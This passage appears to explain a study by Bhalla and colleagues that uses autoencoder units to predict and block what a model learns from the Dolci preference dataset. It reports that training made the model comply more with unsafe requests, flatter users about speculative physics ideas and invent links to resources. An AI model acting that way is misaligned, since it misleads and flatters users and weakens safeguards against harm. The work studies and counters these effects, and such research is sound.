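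Here "preference" means how much more often the units are active in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data corrects for general differences, such as chosen responses being longer. The researchers kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data. They also ran a version that started from groups of similar prompts, to find lessons that applied only in particular situations.

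They then trained the model and compared its responses before and after. Predictions based on responses explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of units changed (R² = 0.9), and those based on prompts explained 58%. These figures come from prompts in Dolci itself, so they do not show that the method predicts behaviour after a distribution shift. The researchers also used autoencoder units both to make the predictions and to measure the changes, so the figures would not be lower if the model learned something the autoencoder could not represent.

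Other tests supported some of the predictions. The analysis suggested that parts of Dolci taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and on standard safety tests the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after training. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of what it learned was to comply more in general. Other parts of the dataset encouraged the model to flatter people with speculative ideas about physics, and to provide links to resources on sensitive topics. Bhalla and colleagues inspected the links the model produced and found that almost all of them were invented.

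To block such lessons, the researchers compared several methods, including removing examples, steering the model's activity during training and inoculation prompting. One of the most effective was to change the reward, the number that training tries to increase:

new reward = reward − λ · (strength of the unwanted property in the response)

A developer can also reverse the sign to strengthen a property. Changing the reward improved refusals of harmful requests most consistently across models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

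Correlated properties were harder to separate. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, they usually reduced others too, such as tables and emoji. Methods that used autoencoder units affected the other kinds less, but they also reduced the target kind less. The best method lowered the average for each of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including the flattery about physics, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

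One of these four was writing fan fiction on questionable themes. The researchers removed the relevant examples from the preference data, but training still increased the behaviour somewhat. They then found many more similar examples in the data from an earlier training stage. Their explanation is that the model had already learned the behaviour at that stage, and that other fan fiction in the preference data was enough to strengthen it.
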